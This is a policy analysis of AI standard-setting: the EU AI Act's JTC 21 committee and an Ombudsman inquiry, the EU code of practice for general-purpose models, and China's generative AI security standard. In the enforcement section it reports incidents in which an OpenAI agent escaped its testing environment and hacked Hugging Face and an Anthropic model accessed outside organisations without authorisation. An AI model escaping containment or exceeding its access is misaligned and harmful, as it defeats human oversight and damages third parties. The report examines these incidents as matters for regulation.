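On 16 July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee that drafts the standards for the AI Act. The Ombudsman investigates EU institutions and has no power over private organisations such as CEN and CENELEC, so the group directed its complaint at the European Commission. It accused the Commission of letting big technology companies dominate the committee and letting the committee work in private.

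Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and ensure a better balance of interests. It modeled these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. According to an earlier inquiry by the European Ombudsman, agendas and minutes should be available in a public register under those rules.

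### Counting the committee's members

Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 participants in JTC 21 in research published in January 2025. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society, according to the questions reproduced in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025).

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership list, so the 143 are the people the group managed to identify, not a random sample. The Commission, which can see the list, replied that it had more than 200 names. Suppose it had exactly 200. More than half of 143 means at least 72 people. Taking that minimum, the corporate share of the whole committee would depend on the 57 experts the group did not find. If none of them worked for a company or consultancy, the share would be the first figure below, and if all of them did, it would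 be the second:

$$\frac{72}{200} = 36\%, \qquad \frac{72+57}{200} \approx 65\%.$$

The sample therefore shows that companies and consultancies had a large presence, but it cannot establish that they had a majority. In the same reply, however, the Commission acknowledged that industry still supplied most participants.

Thirteen months later the European Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. In the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no response rate, and experts who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer.

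The two counts may also differ in how they treat consultants. On a hypothetical committee of 40 company employees, 15 self-employed consultants and 45 others, Corporate Europe Observatory's method would put the corporate share at 55%. If the questionnaire counted the consultants as independents, 60% of the members would come from outside industry. Whether a consultant is independent depends on who pays for the work, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients.

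Neither count measures influence, because an expert who drafts clauses every week has more of it than one who attends two meetings a year. Corporate Europe Observatory also asked about a February 2024 plenary meeting held at Microsoft's Dublin office. This is weak evidence of capture, because national standards bodies take turns hosting the meetings and the next one was at a university in Bath.

### What the two court rulings settled

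The complaint relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) began as an Irish dispute over building stone that had damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The Court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone, even though a private body had written it, because harmonised standards form part of EU law once the Official Journal has published their references. It also held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

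Two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people should have free access to the law. The Commission accepts that this applies to any harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, so a job applicant rejected by screening software should now be able to get EN 18286 from the Commission without buying it.

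Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* to the Commission's president. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings and asked the Commission 13 questions.

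The 2024 judgment concerned finished standards. In a second letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, sent on 30 April 2026, Anjinho pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argues that the ruling creates no overriding public interest in these documents because they are not law. It also argues that publishing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

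The commercial argument is stronger for working drafts, which contain text that the standards bodies will later sell, than for a list of the experts' employers, which contains no such text. The Commission has also cited data protection, which is a reason to withhold people's names but not the number of experts each company has sent.

Whether to publish minutes is harder to decide. Experts may be less willing to compromise if their employers or competitors will read about it, and the committee's code of conduct protects them by restricting what participants may reveal about each other. But outsiders benefit most from reading minutes while they can still object to a draft, before the standard becomes part of EU law.

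Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one working group. The Commission replied in August 2025 that it did not hold them. CEN and CENELEC keep the committee's documents on their own online platform. Five officials from one unit of the Commission's AI Office have access to the committee's folders there, so they can presumably read the minutes. The platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them, so officials cannot tell from it whether one company has placed several experts through different countries.

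### The Commission's defence

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and check the result, but maintained that the standards bodies are responsible for drafting. It says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows EU law and covers the Act's requirements.

Seven Commission officials follow the work as non-voting observers and explain what the Act requires. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also decided to carry out the final reviews itself rather than rely on outside consultants.

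The reviewers use a checklist that covers, for example, whether a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

These checks are substantial, and the Commission has shown that it will turn down a standard. It refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's quality management duty. The AI Office both advises the drafters and judges the result, which creates some risk because officials may be reluctant to reject a text they helped to shape. A larger limitation is that the review cannot show how the committee chose between acceptable options.

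Bias testing is the clearest example. The CV-screening software described earlier looked nearly fair by one measure and much less fair by another. If the future standard required only the first measure, the reviewers might find the standard clear, reproducible and consistent with the Act. Without minutes, the public would not learn whether anyone on the committee had argued for the second measure, or who had opposed it.

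Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the draft standard on bias opened for public comment in October 2026. She recalls that in 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equalities regulator both found that Facebook's algorithm discriminated in how it delivered job advertisements. They ruled after the campaign group Global Witness investigated which users saw the adverts. Equality bodies like these have experience of discrimination cases that most software engineers lack. Their European network, Equinet, takes part in JTC 21 but has no vote.

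### What the Ombudsman decided

In the April letter, Anjinho asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal instruments to require more transparency from the standards bodies. Anjinho also asked how the Commission would handle public requests for documents about the drafting process.

Her decision of 25 November 2026 mostly favoured the Commission. According to its summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewed standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation.

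The European Ombudsman nevertheless encouraged the Commission to "use the means at its disposal" to encourage standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. When she announced the outcome on 27 November, the headline was that she had asked the Commission to enhance transparency, which might suggest a stronger request than she made. Neither her request to the Commission nor any encouragement it gives CEN and CENELEC creates a legal obligation.

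The Commission can put pressure on CEN and CENELEC. Its request for the AI standards already requires them to report every six months, including on how they have enabled small companies and civil society to participate. In a future request, it could ask how many experts each company employs. It also gives them grants, and might attach similar conditions to these.

The Ombudsman found no maladministration in the Commission's conduct. The finding did not settle the larger question behind the complaint, whether private committees should write texts with this much legal effect on fundamental rights, and an inquiry into one institution's conduct could hardly have done so.

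### Faster drafting by fewer people

In October 2025, a few weeks after the inquiry opened, CEN and CENELEC changed the committee's procedures to deliver the late standards sooner. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes two measures. Small groups of experts already active on the committee could work on the drafts, and CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard without the usual formal vote if national bodies had approved the draft at the comment stage.

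Both measures save time but limit participation somewhat. An organisation with one expert can follow a large working group but may have nobody in the small group that settles the wording. Choosing people who are already active also favours employers that could afford to send someone from the start. Without the formal vote, national bodies lose their chance to reject changes made after the comment period.

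The final vote on EN 18286 closed in June 2026, months after comments ended, so the standard seems to have gone through both votes. The shortcut's effect will therefore depend on whether CEN and CENELEC use it for the remaining standards, including the one on bias.

Slow drafting also harms the people the standards are meant to protect, because it has helped delay the high-risk duties. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that work had accelerated significantly by February 2026. Publishing what the small groups changed, and why, would restore some of the lost scrutiny without slowing them much.

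### Who can take part

About 200 participants from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, so about a third of those countries seem to have sent nobody. Consumer, trade union and small business organisations attended, as did Equinet and the children's rights group 5Rights. Other non-profits, such as SaferAI, came in national delegations.

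The EU funds four organisations to represent interests that might otherwise be overlooked. The table shows their average yearly grants, as given in the Commission's reply. These grants cover standards work on every subject, from toys to AI.

| Organisation | Interest | EU grants a year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
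| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work from a distance |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

SBS had a leading role, and its working group handled EN 18286, which counts against the claim that big technology companies control everything. But SBS represents businesses, some of which sell AI. The Commission acknowledges that the four organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process, how standards bodies are run, and a lack of people with the right skills.

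The Commission says anyone else who wants to see the committee's documents can register with their national standards body and ask to take part. This may be difficult in practice. In a July 2024 survey of EU member states, reproduced in SBS's *Annexes survey results* (2024), 8 of the 14 that answered had no office or contact person to help small companies, civil society or academics join national standards work, and only 4 had one for all these groups. ETUC publishes some news of the committee in its newsletters, but warns there that confidentiality rules cover every ongoing project.

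Participation is probably more unequal at the international level. When Corporate Europe Observatory put its questions to the Commission, it said that small companies and academics had less representation at ISO than in Europe. Even the EU-funded organisations find it hard to contribute to international standards, so a standards body in a poor country with few AI specialists is likely to find it harder. According to ISO's 2020 membership figures, most countries had no vote in its AI committee.

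WTO rules may still oblige countries that did not help write an international standard to base their regulations on it. The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that some international standards might suit European interests, partly because European experts had a strong role in writing them. A government that cannot send experts has less chance of getting a standard that suits its own languages, data or public services.

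### The case for industry's large role

The Commission defends industry's central role on practical grounds. Turning a legal requirement into a test takes people who know how AI systems work and fail, many of whom work for companies. Companies are also the main users of the standards, and they can tell the committee when a proposed test is impossible to run or would cost more than the product earns. They can also pay for their own experts' time, and replacing those experts with publicly funded ones would probably cost far more than the roughly €4.2 million a year the EU gives the four organisations for all their standards work.

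The Commission also rejects applying its expert-group rules to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and an AI provider could not honestly say this about rules for its own products. The committee would then lose much of its technical knowledge. This is a good argument against excluding companies but a weak one against disclosure, since experts could declare who pays them and stay on the committee.

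Critics doubt that taking part is enough without power over the result. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, from Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, argues that large corporations can dominate because other groups' input is not binding. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for strengthening these groups with more public funding and a right to chair technical committees. It also calls for the Commission to have the power to name further civil society organisations that would get free access to the work on a particular standard.

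More seats on the committee would improve the drafts. But while lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that extra seats were unlikely to provide the political and legal guidance needed to interpret the Act's requirements. A trade unionist on the committee has no more mandate than an engineer to decide how large a gap society should accept between women and men.

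Requiring standards bodies to publish their experts' employers is a smaller reform and would cost little. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the EU's 2012 law on standardisation. Parliament and the Council could add the requirement to that regulation, so the Commission would not have to persuade the bodies to disclose.

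## The EU code of practice for general-purpose models: safety evidence without a harmonised standard

JTC 21 is not writing standards for the most capable AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because the Commission has not requested any. In October 2026 the European Parliament's researchers noted that the Commission was pointing developers to a voluntary code of practice and presenting it as comparable to harmonised standards. The code lacks the main legal benefit of harmonised standards, the presumption of conformity. It is still probably the most detailed official description of the safety evidence that developers of these models should produce.

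### Why there is a code

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The same article lets providers use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

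A code was also much quicker to write than a standard. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about nine months after it appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and just over three weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August. EN 18286, a standard that covers only quality management, took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request to its citation.

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), is specifically for models with systemic risk. Developers and civil society groups commented on the drafts, but the independent chairs and vice-chairs led the writing. On JTC 21, by contrast, company employees can draft clauses.

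The chairs wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, including many far from the frontier, and urged the Commission to narrow the scope.

### What signing gives, and who signed

A company that signs the code can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by following it. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, while Euronews (2025) expected more inspections for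 companies that don't sign.

These advantages depend largely on how the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, uses its discretion. The safety chapter states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Unlike a provider that follows EN 18286, a signatory has no presumption in its favour if the AI Office doubts its tests.

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code (Kroet, 2025). The Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list.

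Meta refused to sign the code, claiming that it restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path. The Act still applies to Meta. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Meta, Amazon and Google, also criticised the code, calling its burden disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. Amazon and Google signed anyway, which suggests that they thought the legal certainty outweighed the burden.

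### The chain of evidence for one risk

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. It must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or democratic processes. The table shows how the chapter applies to the risk of cyberattacks.

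| Step | What the developer must produce | What it still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | Scenarios in which the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks | How many scenarios, and in how much detail |
| Set acceptance criteria | Measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, with reasons | Where each tier begins; the safety margin |
| Evaluate the model | Results of state-of-the-art tests, using techniques at least as good as real attackers would use | The tests, the scoring and the number of attempts |
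| Bring in outsiders | Any available reports by independent evaluators, or a justification for having none | Which evaluators to appoint |
| Decide on release | A detailed argument that the risk is acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold | Whether the argument is good enough |
| Report to the AI Office | A Model Report with all relevant test results and at least five random samples from each test | How much to include in the public summary |
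| Report incidents | A first report within five days of learning that the model was involved in a serious breach | Whether a suspected link is likely enough to report |

The developer has most freedom in setting the tiers. Suppose it tests whether its model can break into a simulated company network without human help. It sets the dangerous tier at success in 10% of attempts, and the model succeeds in 4 of 100. That seems well below the tier, but a real attacker can try again. If the true rate is 4% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

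$$1-(1-0.04)^{20} \approx 56\%.$$

If the developer had defined the tier as a 10% chance of success for an attacker with 20 attempts, the same model would be far above it. Both tiers are measurable, as the code requires. The developer must also match the techniques of realistic attackers, which is a good reason to count repeated attempts, but the code does not specify whether the tier must count them.

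The code sets no common limit on how capable at hacking a model may be when a developer releases it, although it includes numbers elsewhere. Under the code, a developer's own security should withstand outside hackers comparable to a group of ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. The code also gives 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations.

### Outside evaluators and two ways to do without them

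A developer must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, in addition to running its own tests. These evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, and the developer must not control their conclusions. But the developer still chooses them, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the developer must have no other reason to expect it to be more dangerous. A much more capable model cannot qualify, so this exception should mainly help with smaller or cheaper models. The exception is weakened because a reference model that was on the market before the code was published need not have gone through the code's own assessment.

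A developer can also proceed without outside evaluators if it looked for them early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. This exception is more worrying because it can apply to the most capable model in the world. Few organisations are likely to have both the skills to test such a model and the security to handle it. The developer itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, though it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

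After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as they follow certain rules. These evaluations could reveal problems that a short test before release would miss.

### What the AI Office sees

The developer sends the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately supplies an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Officials do not have to approve either document before the release. The developer generally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

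The random samples let officials read what the model did in a test instead of relying only on the score. But if the developer had wrongly scored one attempt in ten, five random samples would all be correctly scored about 59% of the time. Officials can ask for more samples, so the rule works best if someone at the AI Office has time to read the first five and notice anything unusual.

The public sees much less. Developers publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken their safeguards. An outside researcher may therefore learn that a model stayed below the developer's cyber tier without learning how the developer defined that tier.

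Deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, they send a final report, which must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed.

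### How companies' own frameworks compare

Leading developers had safety frameworks before the code existed. These company policies describe which dangerous capabilities a developer looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies each published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria for how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, quotations and their reasoning.

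Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score any of the twelve received on each criterion would reach 54%, so companies could improve substantially by copying one another. The gap between that hypothetical company and the median was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%.

The table compares some of the study's findings with the code.

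| Subject | Companies' frameworks in the study | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Previously unknown risks | Most companies scored near zero on commitments to find them | A structured search for risks, and open-ended testing |
| Maximum acceptable risk | Every company scored below 25% | Measurable tiers with reasons, but no common limit |
| An executive responsible for overseeing risk | Median score 0%; Anthropic scored 75% | Recommended, and separate from the heads of research and products |
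| Internal audit | Seven of the twelve scored 0% | Recommended |
| Changes to the framework | Some commitments became weaker without clear justification | A log of what changed and why |

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so the percentages do not measure how safe a company's models are. A company may do more or less than it promises. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They took their benchmark from earlier work led by one of the study's co-authors, so another group might have chosen different criteria. The study is most useful for finding what a framework leaves out, because readers can check this against the quotations.

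The frameworks were often vague. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". The code is firmer here, since signatories may proceed only if they determine that the risk is acceptable. But the code also uses "appropriate" throughout, and the developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Did the code change what companies do?

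Analysts disagree about how new the chapter is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expected it to make companies' practices safer. But in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker treats the frameworks the code requires as the ones companies already publish, under another name.

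Both views are partly right. The basic method of setting capability tiers and attaching safeguards to them came from the companies. OpenAI had "High" and "Critical" levels before the code existed. Much of the code's detail goes further, including safety margins, random samples, deadlines for reporting incidents and forecasts of when a developer will reach its next tier.

OpenAI's 2025 report for the Hiroshima framework, for example, left out how often outside testers' attacks on GPT-4o had succeeded. A Model Report under the code on the same tests would have to include all the results relevant to systemic risk and explain how OpenAI scored them and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. Only the AI Office would be sure to see all of this information. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's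 *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

There is little direct evidence that a company added a test or held back a model because of the code. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had outlined how its work fits the code. A company can write such an account by matching the code's measures to its existing practices. Any improvement in frameworks since the SaferAI study could be due to the code or to California's SB 53, which has also required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026.

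Governance would be the best place to look for a change, since most of the frameworks scored badly there. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), which explains how to interpret the code's measures on who is responsible for risk and includes a detailed checklist. If companies that had no executive overseeing risk in 2025 appoint one now, outsiders could see that without access to confidential tests.

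### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, require corrective measures and impose fines. Incidents involving AI agents that summer gave it an early reason to use these powers. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 31 July senior Commission officials responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

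On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These may matter more than the requests because employees can report what a company leaves out of its answers.

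The Commission then sharpened its language. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

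In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the summer's incidents, and that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

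By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had not yet publicly found that either company had broken the Act.

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026; Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), presumably because the Act regulates models on the EU market and a model under test may not be on it yet. The code covers testing more clearly, since signatories commit to managing risks during development as well as after release, isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves out, and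 reporting cyberattacks. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, so OpenAI or Anthropic could fall short of the code and still argue that it broke no law.

The incidents also show the limits of the evidence. Both companies had signed the code and had safety frameworks, and Anthropic's scored highest in the SaferAI study, but their agents still broke into other organisations' systems. This is a good reason for the AI Office to run its own tests, although the frameworks may still be useful, since nobody knows how many incidents they prevented.

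It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough staff to do so. The code's chairs wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people, and Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) records criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November several campaign groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, called on EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' declared computing use and test results. Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

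### Should Europe wait for a formal standard?

The best reason to delay writing a standard is that nobody yet knows how to test these models well. A standard could require a test that is out of date before the Commission cites the standard. If the Commission requested one in January 2027 and it took as long as EN 18286, the Commission would cite it in mid-2030. The code can change faster. Its chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The code's requirement to use "state-of-the-art" methods should also become stricter as methods improve.

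A presumption of conformity would also be risky at this stage. Once a developer had followed the standard, the AI Office would have to prove that something was wrong with the developer's model, even if researchers had since found that the standard's tests missed a dangerous ability. The people best able to write the tests mostly work for the few companies that would have to pass them, so the complaint about JTC 21 would apply even more strongly here.

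But waiting leaves important decisions with the developers. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing the rules against definitions that providers partly set themselves. The code's glossary supports this concern, since it defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best. If all of them tested too little, their testing would still count as best practice. "State of the art" has to go beyond best practice, but an official who thinks a test falls short has no agreed text to cite. Companies that want to invest in safety also get less certainty than a standard would give them.

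Standards bodies could start with the parts that are less likely to become outdated. A standard could require developers to report success rates for both single and repeated attempts, the tools and computing power they gave the model, and how many transcripts a person had read. Standards bodies wouldn't have to agree on how dangerous a model is allowed to be, and the Model Reports would be much easier to compare.

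Setting the limits is a political decision, as it is for bias in recruitment software. The AI Office is well placed to propose them because it alone receives every signatory's cyber tiers and the reasons for them. Martino Lena suggests a public taxonomy of the choices developers make, such as what they count as "safe" and when they stop testing. If the AI Office published the range of tiers without naming companies, outsiders could see how much developers' tiers differ, and the most lenient developer would have to defend its choice, at least to the officials who know its identity.

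## China's generative AI security standard: numerical pass marks before release

The EU's code of practice lets each developer decide how good at hacking its model may be when released. China's national standard for generative AI covers different risks and sets numerical pass marks. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, though a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has little choice but to follow it.

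### The committee and the regulator

Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the cybersecurity committee of the Standardization Administration of China, wrote the standard. CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), names 41 drafting organisations. Twenty-three are companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The others are universities, laboratories and state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The list does not show who wrote which clause. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of drafting organisations for the AI Act's standards.

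The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. It works closely with the committee, TC260. For example, the CAC's data and technology centre helped draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a guide to the safe use of AI that TC260 released for comment in January 2026.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, binding rules issued in July 2023, require some providers to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. Article 17 applies this duty to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", as translated in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise explains that this generally covers all chatbots and image generators open to the public.

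Article 17 contains no pass marks, so TC260 supplied them. In its 2024 technical document, TC260-003, the committee told companies to assess themselves by its tests when they filed, and to submit the report. The introduction to the national standard is less direct, describing the text as supporting filing, testing and evaluation. But *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a study of AI agents with a passage on Chinese law, treats the standard as something providers must satisfy. The regulator can enforce it by withholding a filing number. TC260's next step may be firmer, since China has announced a mandatory national standard for AI agents.

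### From technical document to national standard

TC260 released a first draft in October 2023 and the finished technical document, which CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) translates, on 29 February 2024. A draft of the national standard followed in May 2024, and the government issued the final version on 25 April 2025. The main thresholds stayed the same, but other parts changed:

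| Subject | TC260-003, 2024 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% mark for answers | In the chapter on assessment | In the main requirements |
| Marks for refusing questions | In the chapter on assessment | In an appendix "for reference" |
| Another company's foundation model | Only one that has completed filing | No such clause |
| Supply of chips and software | The provider assesses its security | No such clause |
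| Long-term risks | The provider pays "close attention" to them | No such clause |
| Hidden backdoors in the model | Not mentioned | Regular inspections |
| Models that run on phones and other devices | Not mentioned | Content checks, safety logs and updates |

The Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), marks both appendices as informative. A company could therefore argue that it may test refusals in its own way, but this would be risky because an official reviewing the filing can still judge it against the appendix.

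The clause on long-term risks covered AI that might deceive people, copy or modify itself, or help with malware and biological or chemical weapons. Dropping the clause did not make any test easier, because it had none attached, but it removed the part of the Chinese text closest to the EU code's concept of systemic risk.

### The tests

The table gives the figures in the national standard. The 5% limit for data sources and the 90% mark for answers are requirements, and the other figures come from the reference appendix.

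| What the developer checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not specified | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable when people judge, and again when software does |
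| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The developer builds the question banks itself and should update them at least once a month. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. A refusal nearly always qualifies, so a model that refused everything could score close to 100% on the answers test. It would fail the separate test of questions it should not refuse, which have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", along with topics such as gender and health. The model therefore has to answer questions about Chinese politics without producing any of the political risks.

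The 90% mark applies to the model's output before other software processes it, so a company cannot pass by adding a filter that deletes bad answers. This gives companies a reason to train the desired behaviour into the model.

These numbers measure only content. The standard also requires providers to monitor for attacks, including malicious instructions planted in the model's input, but under the reference method, assessors only look for monitoring documents and logs. The standard therefore sets no pass mark for how well a model resists such instructions. CAISI found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were vulnerable to them.

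### Political control and safety

The 31 risks fall into five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets, unfair competition |
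| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, breaches of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or counselling |

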